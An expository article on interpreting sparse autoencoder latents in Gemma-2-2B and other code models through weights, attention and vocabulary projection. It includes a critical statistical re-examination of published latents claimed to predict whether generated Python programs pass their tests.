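# Interpreting sparse autoencoder latents in code models through weights and attention attribution

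## Latents, weights and attention in a model that writes code

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary by how well it would continue that text. Between input and output, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, very shallow network that researchers train to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few parts, each contributed by one *latent*. Some latents are active only where the text has a recognizable property. In a model that writes programs, the property might be a loop, a missing value, or a task on which the finished program will fail its tests.

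Researchers can know when a latent is active without knowing what it does, meaning how the model's output would change if the latent were inactive. Weights and attention both provide evidence about this. Weights are numbers fixed by training, and multiplying the autoencoder's weights by the model's shows which parts of the model would respond to a given latent. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one place in a text to another, and an active latent can redirect it.

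The term "code model" includes general language models that people use to write code. For instance, Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-2B, a general model from Google, for latents linked to correct and incorrect Python programs. Gemma-2-2B's training text consists mainly of English web documents, code and scientific articles, and the model is small enough that its actual dimensions can serve as a concrete example.

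### Tokens and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, short pieces of text from its vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens. Its tokenizer keeps whitespace and splits numbers into digits, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes, so the number 16 in a test case becomes two tokens. Both properties matter more for code than for prose. Python uses indentation to mark which statements belong to a loop or a function, and a line break usually ends a statement. Because the tokenizer keeps whitespace, the spaces at the start of a line and the break at its end are tokens too, and the model keeps an internal state for them as it does for a variable name.

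That internal state is the residual stream: one vector per token position, with 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each of the model's 26 layers then adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP (a feed-forward block that works on every position separately). *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the update for a token as

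new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds to it. What an early layer writes stays available to much later layers unless a layer in between cancels it by writing its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this.

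Although each block adds its output to the stream, the model as a whole is not linear, because the blocks compute those outputs through nonlinear steps. Gemma 2 also rescales vectors at the start and end of every attention and MLP block. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream at layer 16 therefore knows exactly how the stream changes at that point, but has to measure the effect on later layers.

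### What an attention head does

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention block in Gemma-2-2B consists of eight heads that work in parallel, and each head applies four matrices. The first, W_Q, turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector q. The second, W_K, turns the stream at the current position and at every earlier one into a key vector k. Later positions are out of reach. The head then computes a score for each pair:

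score = q·k / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 256 in this model, so the head divides each dot product by 16. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. If three positions have dot products of 48, 16 and 0, their scores are 3, 1 and 0, and their weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. (Gemma 2 also smoothly compresses the scores into the range from −50 to 50 before the softmax, which barely changes values this small.) Because the weights must sum to one, a position can lose attention when another position's score rises, even if its own score stays the same. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

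The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information the head moves to the current position. W_V turns the stream at each position into a value vector. The head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and W_O converts the average into a vector of 2,304 entries, which the head adds to the stream at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices matter only in pairs. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the split with a text where "Aunt" appears again after an earlier "Aunt Sally". The QK circuit matches the new "Aunt" with the earlier one, so the head attends to the word that followed it, "Sally". The OV circuit then copies "Sally" to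 the current position. Such a head has many opportunities to act in a program that repeatedly calls the same method on the same object.

An active latent can therefore enter a head's computation by more than one route. Through the query it changes where its own position attends, and through the key it changes how much attention later positions give to its own. It can also leave the attention weights alone and alter the value, so that the same positions receive different content. (The derivation by Elhage and colleagues leaves out biases and normalization, so products of weights taken from a real model such as Gemma 2 are approximations.)

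### From the residual stream to the next token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one column of 2,304 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the stream with a token's column is that token's logit, or raw score, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In the 2B model, this matrix has 256,128 × 2,304 entries, which make up all of the 590 million embedding parameters that *Gemma 2* (2024) lists and more than a fifth of the model's total parameters.

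The next token depends only on the logits at the last position. This is also the only position with access to the entire prompt, because no position can use information from later ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to decide where to search for a mechanism. Tahimic and Cheng likewise read the model's state at the final token of the prompt, just before the program begins.

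A vector that enters the residual stream at layer 16 can reach the logits by the direct path, straight along the stream to the unembedding, or by changing what later heads and MLPs compute. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding, called the vocabulary projection, measures only the direct path.

### Why the stream needs taking apart

The 2,304 entries of the stream do not each stand for one thing, and neither do single neurons in the MLPs. Tahimic and Cheng give the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can contain only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model assigns features to these nearly perpendicular directions,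 each feature interferes a little with the others. The total interference stays small as long as only a few features are present at any one token.

Sparsity limits the ways a vector can be decomposed. Given, say, 16,384 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, any vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. Requiring nearly all the coefficients to be zero rules out most of these. If the model does combine only a few features at a time, the remaining sums have a fair chance of resembling the combination it uses.

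Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 autoencoders of this kind for the Gemma 2 models, with between 16,384 and about a million latents each. For a residual stream vector x, the encoder computes all the activations f at once, and the decoder builds an approximation x̂ from them:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent has one set of weights in W_enc, its encoder direction, and one in W_dec, its decoder direction. The encoder takes the dot product of x with the encoder direction and adds a bias. JumpReLU then leaves the result unchanged if it exceeds the latent's learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1.2, a result of 0.8 gives an activation of 0 and a result of 3.5 gives 3.5. The decoder multiplies each active latent's decoder direction by its activation and adds the products. Lieberum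 and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length one, so a latent with an activation of 3.5 contributes a vector of length 3.5.

The threshold addresses a fault in earlier designs, which set only negative inputs to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) that the encoder's result is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent, so these designs let through many false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks every genuine activation. A separate threshold removes them while leaving genuine activations at full size.

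Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the number of active latents. The two aims pull against each other, and some of x always escapes. Writing ε for what is left over, and d₁, d₂ and so on for the decoder directions, the full account of the stream at one position is

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec + ε.

To test how much ε matters, Lieberum and colleagues replaced x with x̂ while the model ran and measured how much worse its predictions became. Predictions consistently worsened more with autoencoders on the residual stream than with those on the output of a single attention or MLP block, although both missed about the same share of variance. They conjecture that even small errors in the residual stream spread because all later layers depend on it. An explanation in terms of latents covers only x̂, so it omits any information in ε that the model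 uses.

Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" to the more common "feature" because a latent is something an autoencoder has learned, while a feature is something the model itself is supposed to represent. They list whether the two coincide as an open problem.

### Three questions about one latent

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as a pair of directions, because the encoder direction reads from the residual stream and the decoder direction writes to it. This separates the question of what activates the latent from the question of what it writes when active. A third question is which later computation uses what it writes.

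A hypothetical latent shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher finds a latent in a middle layer that is active on every token inside an unclosed bracket. In the unfinished line `area = max(width, height`, it is active on `width`, the comma and `height`.

The token alone cannot activate the latent, since the latent stays at zero when `height` appears outside a bracket. Some earlier attention head must have attended to the opening bracket and written information about it to the residual stream, and the latent's encoder direction aligns with that information.

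On the direct path, the latent's decoder direction might only lower the logits of `return` and `def`, which Python does not allow inside brackets. It may not raise the logit of the closing bracket, as the label might suggest, because a closing bracket would be a mistake at most positions inside a bracket, and the latent responds the same way to round and square brackets.

Later layers could use the latent differently. A head two layers up might read the decoder direction through its query, attend to the opening bracket, and copy over whether it was round or square. A later MLP would then raise the logit of `)` or `]` once the list of arguments was complete. The latent would be essential to closing brackets correctly, but its vocabulary projection would not show this. The model might also use the latent for indentation, since a line break inside brackets does not end a Python statement and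 the next line has to be indented accordingly.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), notes that the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, describes a similar real case. It uses latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When the model was asked for the color of grass, two latents activated on the same token. Both fired in green-related contexts and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second latent's strongest links were to later latents for hexadecimal color codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

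Anthropic's researchers then assembled ten groups of such lookalikes and had a language model guess which member of each group would change the answer to a given prompt. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. When the model was given only the texts that most activate each latent, it scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding its links to later latents brought the score to 0.381. Ten groups is a small sample and 0.381 is still a poor score, but the improvement suggests that links to later latents carry information that the activating texts and promoted tokens lack.

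Examining the weights partly answers all three questions without running the model. Liu and Deng multiply the encoder direction by the embedding to find tokens that would activate the latent, and the decoder direction by the unembedding to find tokens it would promote. They also multiply the decoder direction by the next layer's W_Q and W_K to see how the latent would change a head's queries and keys. These products take little compute, even for every latent in an autoencoder.

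Weight analysis works least well for the first question when a latent depends on context. The encoder direction of the bracket latent might well line up with the embedding of `(`, but comparing it with embeddings won't reveal that the latent is also active on `height`, because that activation comes from what earlier layers have computed. For the third question, weights show which heads could respond to the latent. Whether a head does respond depends on the prompt, which determines how strongly the latent activates and which other positions compete for the head's attention.

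Liu and Deng therefore pair their weight calculations with an intervention on a real prompt. They set the latent's activation to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the stream once, and then run the rest of the model. This tests claims about what a latent writes and what uses it, but they point out that it doesn't test claims about what switches it on. The result also depends on the prompt. If every open bracket in a prompt is round, the model may well write `)` without the bracket latent, and a researcher who tried only these prompts would conclude that the latent does nothing.

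## Choosing a latent and checking its label

Tahimic and Cheng searched for latents whose activation differed between the problems that Gemma-2-2B solved and those it failed. A search like this produces latents with provisional labels, such as "active when the program will fail". Anyone who then studies a latent's weights will look for a mechanism that fits its label, so it makes sense to check the label first.

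### The problems, the prompt and the point of measurement

The problems came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of about 1,000 short programming tasks with tests. Each prompt contained a task description, three test cases, and the comment `# Solution:`, which Tahimic and Cheng call the code initiator. In their example, the description asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid, and one test is `assert min_cost([[1, 2, 3], [4, 8, 2], [1, 5, 3]], 2, 2) == 8`. The comment is there to get Gemma-2-2B to start writing code, because the base version of the model was not trained to follow instructions.

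The model wrote one program per problem at temperature 0, always choosing the token with the highest logit. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests and incorrect otherwise, so a nearly perfect solution with one wrong boundary has the same label as an empty function.

The Gemma Scope autoencoders converted the residual stream at the last prompt token into latent activations at each layer. Tahimic and Cheng chose this token because earlier research had found that the tokens at the end of an instruction collect information about the whole question. At that point the model has not yet written the program, so a latent can at best predict an error. Its activation can depend on the description, the tests and the comment, but not on a mistake in the code.

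Tahimic and Cheng used half of the problems to choose latents, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for their analyses. Before choosing, they discarded every latent that was active on more than 2% of pile-10k, a sample of general text. This filter keeps them from choosing a latent that responds to a common language pattern. It doesn't exclude latents that respond to the format of the prompt, because that format is rare in general text but appears in every MBPP problem.

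### Two scores from research on hallucination

Both selection scores come from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate whether a Gemma 2 model recognizes a basketball player, film, city or song. They asked the model for facts about each entity. They counted the entity as known if the model got at least two right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

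Their first score, the separation score, compares how often a latent is active in two groups. Applied to programs, it is

s = (share of failing programs on which the latent is active) − (share of passing programs on which it is active)

The score ignores how strongly the latent is active. Ferrando and colleagues used the second score, the t-statistic, to find latents that differ by degree between correct and incorrect answers:

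t = (mean activation, failing − mean activation, passing) / √(variance, failing / n_failing + variance, passing / n_passing)

Here n is the number of programs in each group. The denominator estimates how much the difference in means would vary by chance, so t is large when the means are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

A latent can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, a latent that is active on every prompt, with an average activation of 5 before failing programs and 4 before passing ones, has a separation score of zero, but its t-statistic may be very high. Tahimic and Cheng used the t-statistic to choose latents for predicting the outcome and the separation score to choose latents for steering, reasoning that steering needs a latent that works more like an on/off switch. Swapping the two groups only changes the sign of each score, so each score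 produces a single ranking, with a "correct" latent at one end and an "incorrect" latent at the other.

| Latent | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L16-14439 | correct-predicting | t = 5.086 |
| L19-5441 | incorrect-predicting | t = 5.680 |
| L16-11225 | correct-steering | s = 0.221 |
| L25-2853 | incorrect-steering | s = 0.201 |

The names give the layer and the latent's index in that layer's autoencoder.

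The separation scores are low for something described as a switch. L16-11225's score of 0.221 could mean that it was active before 60% of passing programs and 38% of failing ones, but Tahimic and Cheng report only the difference between the two shares. By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found latents that were active almost exclusively on known entities or almost exclusively on unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also scored each latent separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked the latents by their lowest score, so a latent that worked only for films would rank low. Tahimic and Cheng selected for the highest score across all problems combined. They could have set a similarly strict condition by dividing MBPP into, for instance, string, list and arithmetic tasks.

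### What the error latent flags

To use a latent as a predictor, a researcher sets a threshold and flags every program whose prompt produces an activation above it. For L19-5441, Tahimic and Cheng report a precision of 0.703 (the share of flagged programs that failed) and a recall of 0.985 (the share of failing programs that were flagged). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that developers could use the latent as an alarm to decide which programs to review.

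Whether 0.821 is a good score depends on how many programs failed. Tahimic and Cheng give a pass rate of 29.9% but no counts, so the counts here are reconstructed from their percentages. A test set of 388 programs, with 116 passing and 272 failing, reproduces both the pass rate and the percentages from their later interventions: 14.66% is 17 of 116, 83.62% is 97 of 116, and 4.04% is 11 of 272.

With these counts, a recall of 0.985 means the latent flagged 268 of the 272 failing programs. A precision of 0.703 means it flagged 381 programs in total, including 113 of the 116 that passed. Of the seven programs it didn't flag, four failed.

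A rule that labels every program wrong, without using the model, has a precision of 272/388, or 0.701, and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.824, slightly higher than the latent's. A developer who relied on the latent as an alarm would skip reviewing seven programs, four of which contain errors. Tahimic and Cheng also suggest using the latent to decide when to steer, to leave correct programs alone, but at this threshold the model would still be steered on nearly all correct programs.

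The same calculation for the "correct" latent gives a different picture:

| | L19-5441, "will fail" | L16-14439, "will pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged, of 388 | 381 | 265 |
| Flagged rightly | 268 | 96 |
| Flagged wrongly | 113 | 169 |
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.362 |
| Precision from flagging everything | 0.701 | 0.299 |
| Recall | 0.985 | 0.828 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.504 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.824 | 0.460 |

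The "error" latent has a higher F1 than the "correct" latent (0.821 against 0.504) because failing programs are more than twice as common as passing ones, which makes a high F1 easier to reach for failure. Tahimic and Cheng instead attribute the gap to an asymmetry in the model, which they say represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness. Yet only the "correct" latent, L16-14439, does better than flagging every program. Of the programs it flagged, 36% passed, compared with 16% of those it didn't flag.

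AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the base rate or on a choice of threshold. For the "incorrect" latent, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing program has a higher activation than a randomly chosen passing one, counting ties as half. For the "correct" latent, it is the probability that the passing program has the higher activation. A score of 0.5 means the latent ranks programs no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups completely. Both latents score about 0.6, so they are about equally informative, though neither is very much so.

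An AUROC of 0.6 is compatible with an alarm that flags nearly everything if the researchers set the threshold to maximize F1. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (rightly flagged) / (all flagged + all that should be flagged)

Flagging one more program adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if that program has probability p of failing, adds 2p to the numerator on average. This raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.82, flagging any program with more than a 41% chance of failing raises F1. When 70% of all programs fail and the latent is only weakly informative, almost every program exceeds that cutoff. For the "correct" latent, the cutoff is a 25% chance of passing, which is close enough to the overall pass rate of 30% that a weak signal can rule some programs out.

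Activations are never negative, so each of the 381 flagged programs can exceed the threshold only if the latent is active at the last token of its prompt. L19-5441 must therefore be active on at least 98% of the test prompts, even though the filter excludes latents that are active on more than 2% of general text. It may well respond to the prompt's format or to Python exercises in general, with a strength that varies slightly with the chance of failure. "Prompt for a short Python exercise" would then be a better label than "error". Tahimic and Cheng describe the latent as a detector of anomalies such as null indicators, but they base this on the tokens it promotes, not on the texts that activate it.

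### Why F1 rises with temperature

Tahimic and Cheng repeated the test at temperatures up to 1.4. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. The error latent's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, and they conclude that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is.

However, the model computes the activation at the last prompt token before it samples any part of the program. For a given prompt, the activation is the same at every temperature, and only the labels change. If more programs fail, the F1 from calling every program wrong rises too. With q as the share that fails, it is

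F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

An alarm that flags every program as failing has an F1 of 0.824 when 70% fail, 0.947 when 90% fail and 0.986 when about 97% fail. Highly random sampling could plausibly break that many programs, since one badly chosen token is often enough. Such an alarm would therefore produce the same rise in F1. Base rates can also explain the decline that Tahimic and Cheng report for the "correct" latent. If only 3% of programs pass, flagging everything as correct has an F1 of about 0.06.

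Sampling also limits what these latents can predict. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a passing program on one attempt and a failing one on the next, while the latent's activation is identical both times. At best, the activation can track how likely the model is to solve the problem, which is closer to "difficulty" than to "error". A useful baseline would be a classifier that uses only simple features of the prompt, such as its length or the number of arguments in the test cases. If that classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.6, there would be little reason to attribute the latents' result to an internal judgment of correctness.

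### What a search over 426,000 latents finds by chance

The search covered every layer, and the four indices are consistent with Gemma Scope's smallest autoencoders. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses those autoencoders for another purpose, reports a total of 425,984 latents. Even if none of these latents were related to correctness, the best one would look impressive on the problems used to choose it.

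This rough estimate assumes that the groups don't really differ, that the latents are independent, and that each t-statistic follows a standard normal distribution. The highest of 425,984 t-statistics would then average about 4.7. It would reach 5.086, the score of the "correct" latent, in 7% or 8% of searches, and 5.680, the score of the "error" latent, in about 0.3%.

The real number of competing latents is smaller. The 2% filter removed some, and many others are presumably never active at the end of an MBPP prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example changed their activation between an input and a corrupted version of it. With fewer competitors, the published scores are harder to explain by chance. But sparse activations are mostly zeros with a few large values, and the normal distribution may approximate the extremes of such data poorly.

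Separation scores have the same problem. If the test set of 388 is 40% of the problems, the half used for selection has about 485, of which about 145 passed. A latent that is active on half the prompts regardless of the outcome would have a separation score of zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a score of 0.201 is four standard errors from zero. If the search included about 2,000 such latents, the best would reach that score by chance about one time in twenty.

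The t-statistic formula that Tahimic and Cheng print differs from the one Ferrando and colleagues used. Ferrando and colleagues include every response, with a zero wherever the latent is inactive. Tahimic and Cheng's formula calculates the means and standard deviations from non-zero activations only, but still divides the variances by the total number of programs in each group. A latent that is active on nearly all failing programs and hardly any passing ones could score zero if its average strength when active is the same in both groups.

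The printed formula can also produce very large scores from very little data. Suppose a latent is active on only four of the 485 programs, with activations of 5.0 and 5.2 on two passing programs and 2.0 and 2.2 on two failing ones. The means are 5.1 and 2.1, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The formula divides the difference of 3 by √(0.01/145 + 0.01/340), which is about 0.01, so t is about 300. With two activations per group, the correct denominator would be 0.1, making t about 30.

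With hundreds of thousands of latents, some would very likely be in this position, yet the highest published score is 5.680. The code that Tahimic and Cheng ran may therefore have averaged over all activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did, or required a minimum number of non-zero ones. The two versions give nearly the same result for L19-5441 because the latent is active on almost every prompt. But someone who implements the printed formula for a new search could select a latent that is active on four programs.

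A permutation test would account for these uncertainties together. The researcher shuffles the pass and fail labels among the selection problems, recomputes every latent's score, records the highest, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the highest shuffled score equals or exceeds the highest real score in 20 of the thousand rounds, chance alone would produce a score that high about 2% of the time. The test accounts for correlations between latents and works with any version of the formula. It also takes little compute, because it reuses the stored activations. Tahimic and Cheng report significance tests for their interventions but not for the search.

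However, they kept the test problems out of the search. The highest t-statistic is biased upward because the search selected for it, but the AUROC of about 0.6 avoids this bias because it comes from problems that had no influence on the choice. With 116 passing and 272 failing programs, its standard error is about 0.03, so 0.6 is roughly three standard errors above 0.5. The two predicting latents therefore probably carry some information about whether a program passes.

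Testing a latent on held-out problems doesn't reveal what information it carries. The held-out problems share a benchmark and a prompt template with the selection problems, so a latent that tracks prompt length in one half will also track it in the other. The test also doesn't establish that the chosen latent is special, because the runner-up might predict just as well and a different random half might lead to a different choice. Repeating the search on several random halves would show how often the same latent ranks first.

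Ferrando and colleagues went further in testing their entity latents, using the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. On these songs, the latents for unknown entities were active more often and the latents for known entities less often, as expected from their labels. Their latent for wrong answers, which they chose by its t-statistic, is more comparable to the code latents. They found it in a much smaller search, of a single layer in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.732 on held-out questions. General texts that strongly activate it mention causes under investigation or undisclosed details. These independent texts fit the latent's label, whereas the label "error" for L19-5441 lacks this kind of support.

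### Latents for bugs and for the roles of variables

Two other studies of code avoid some of these problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of Java functions, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed. The two versions perform the same task and share most of their text, so a difference between them can't simply reflect task difficulty. The model also processes the finished code, so a latent could respond to the bug itself.

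Melo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B on 90 recent bugs from GitHub, 162 bugs that other researchers had inserted into the HumanEval benchmark, and 488 bugs from older open-source projects. For each latent, they averaged the absolute difference in activation between the buggy and fixed versions. They used the latents with the largest averages as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its best F1 was 0.89 on the GitHub bugs, 0.76 on the older projects and 0.67 on HumanEval.

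Each collection is half buggy and half fixed, so calling every function buggy gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The HumanEval result is therefore no better than flagging everything. The GitHub result is well above that baseline, but Melo and colleagues reserved only 20% of the data for testing, or about 36 functions, so each additional mistake would lower the accuracy by almost three percentage points. They also compared many layers and several numbers of latents but describe only training and test sets, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

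Their selection score also makes a single latent hard to label, because it uses the absolute difference and so discards the direction of the change. A latent that rises in half of the buggy functions and falls in the other half scores as high as one that rises in all of them. A high score shows that the latent responds to the edits, but this might only be because fixes tend to add a condition or move a string. The random forest can still find useful combinations of latents, but that doesn't make any one of them a "bug latent". Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may reflect superficial patterns. They cite Heap and others, who found that autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights produced latents that seemed about as interpretable as those from a trained transformer.

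*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) studies variable roles, which are easier to define than correctness. The roles come from a taxonomy in the psychology of programming that classifies variables by their behavior. A "gatherer" accumulates values, a "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, such as the running minimum in a loop. A program-analysis tool labeled variables with eleven such roles across 126,926 files.

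Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it, in the same language and with similar surface features. They then compared several ways of recovering the role from five models, including Gemma-2-2B. The best single latent had an average AUROC between 0.722 and 0.782, depending on the model. A probe (a linear classifier) trained on the residual stream reached 0.906 to 0.913, and one trained on 64 latents reached 0.853 to 0.878. A model can hold much more information about a property than any one latent does, so the AUROC of 0.6 for L19-5441 doesn't mean that Gemma-2-2B has only weak information about whether it will solve a problem.

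Vasson and colleagues also compared single latents with a classifier that uses only the text, a baseline that the correctness latents need too. For most-wanted holders, a classifier based on short character sequences in the code had an average precision of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.75 for the single latents and 0.50 for random scoring. A label such as "running minimum" would be hard to defend by prediction alone if short character sequences predict the role better.

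They then tested the definition with 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role and left most of the code in place. Single latents ranked the original above the edited version in 62% to 71% of cases, the text classifier in 75%, and the probes on the residual stream in 81% to 88%. With fixed thresholds, however, even the probes assigned the role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. An alarm has to judge one program at a time, so a probe that ranks pairs well may still raise many false alarms.

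The probes' accuracy depended heavily on where they read the model's state. They ranked original and edited versions little better than chance at the variable's own name (50% to 59%), but reached 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. In a line like `total = total + x`, the name on the left comes before the expression that makes the variable a gatherer, just as Tahimic and Cheng's last prompt token comes before the program. *CodeCircuit* (2026) instead looks for correctness in attribution graphs of individual lines of code, which trace how a model's internal components contribute to its output.

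The labels also need checking. In a sample of 660 variables, the tool found no role in 324 and human annotators found none in 232, so some of the variables labeled as having no role did have one. Agreement between the tool and the annotators also varied by role, with an F1 of 0.950 for most-wanted holders and 0.549 for variables that hold the most recent value. Correctness labels can be wrong too, because they depend on three tests per problem, which a wrong program can sometimes pass.

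A latent can match its label on every example in a benchmark and still have a broader meaning elsewhere. Vasson and colleagues associate latent 3404 in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B with most-wanted holders, and it is active on `if x < min` and the assignment that follows. Its description on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows texts on which latents are active, is "highest or lowest extremes". The latent is also active on an English sentence about finding the lowest fares.

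## Reading a latent's decoder direction as output tokens

The vocabulary projection shows which tokens' logits a latent raises or lowers on the direct path. It adapts the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a model's intermediate states as if they were final ones. Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the logit lens to sparse autoencoder latents in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*.

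### From a direction to a ranking

The researcher applies the model's final normalization to the latent's decoder direction, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix and sorts the tokens by score. Ignoring normalization for now, suppose a toy model has a three-entry residual stream and a three-token vocabulary, and a latent has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Token | Its column in the unembedding | Score | Score × activation of 3.5 |
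|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| newline | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| `return` | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | −0.1 | −0.35 |

Each score is a dot product. For `None` it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.4, which is 1.5 higher than the score for `return`. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, an activation of 1 multiplies the odds of `None` over `return` by e^1.5, or about 4.5. An activation of 3.5 multiplies them by e^(3.5 × 1.5), or about 190, so weak activations change the odds much less than their size suggests.

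As with attention weights, only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the newline becomes less likely here although its logit stays the same. In a real vocabulary, even a token with a positive score can become less likely if the latent raises the logits of most other tokens by more.

Gemma 2's final normalization divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. The division affects every token's score equally, so it leaves the ranking unchanged, but the scales can change it. If they were 2, 0.25 and 1 in the toy model, the direction would become (1.2, 0.2, 0). `None` would still score 1.4, but `return` would rise to 0.5 and overtake the newline. Researchers can fold the scales into the unembedding once and reuse the result for every latent.

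Dividing by the root mean square changes the size of the scores. A vector of length one with 2,304 entries has a root mean square of 1/48, so normalizing it makes every score 48 times as large. Liu and Deng normalize each decoder direction on its own, while EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source interpretability tools, multiplies the decoder direction by the unembedding without normalizing it.

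Neither version gives the change in a logit on a real prompt, because the model divides by the root mean square of the whole stream, including the contributions of all other latents and the autoencoder's error. In the toy model, an activation of 3.5 raises the logit of `None` by about 2.5 if the root mean square is 2, but by only about 0.5 if it is 10.

The lowest-scoring tokens matter too. If the bracket latent from the earlier example only lowered certain logits, its top tokens would look random. Bloom and Lin summarize a latent's scores across all tokens by their standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. Positive skewness points to a long tail of promoted tokens, and negative skewness to a long tail of suppressed ones. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have far more extreme scores than the rest. These statistics help a researcher decide which end of the ranking to read, and whether either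 end is worth reading.

### The lists for the four correctness latents

Tahimic and Cheng inspected the highest-scoring tokens of each latent they had chosen:

| Latent | Label | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| L19-5441 | incorrect-predicting | `none`, `None` and `NONE`, each twice; a Japanese word for "none"; `SourceChecksum` |
| L16-14439 | correct-predicting | `edea`, the marker for the end of a text, strings of repeated characters |
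| L16-11225 | correct-steering | spaces, tabs, comments |
| L25-2853 | incorrect-steering | variants of "eight" |

The duplicates in the first row are presumably versions with and without a leading space. The six spellings of "none" score between 0.94 and 1.35, and `edea` scores 2.10. Tahimic and Cheng don't explain how they handled normalization, so these values are useful for comparing tokens but can't be converted into probabilities. They also list only the promoted tokens, so we don't know which tokens the four latents suppress.

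Their description of L19-5441 as a detector of null indicators at least fits the printed tokens. They also conclude that L16-14439 is active on the formatting of well-structured code, even when the code is wrong. The tokens printed for L16-14439 don't support this, since `edea` and strings of repeated characters have little to do with formatting Python.

A list can look strange because the dot product depends on the length of a token's column as well as its direction. In the toy model, a rare token with the column (3, 0, 0) would score 1.8 and outrank `None`, even though `None` points in almost the same direction as the latent (a cosine similarity of 0.99, against 0.6 for the rare token). To check for this, a researcher can compute the lists of a few hundred other latents in layer 16. If `edea` is near the top of many of them, its high rank is little evidence of what L16-14439 in particular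 does. The latent may also affect the output only through later layers and not through the direct path, in which case its top tokens are just the highest of a set of scores with no meaningful pattern.

### How often the top tokens belong together

Liu and Deng measured how common interpretable lists are. They computed three numbers for every latent in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

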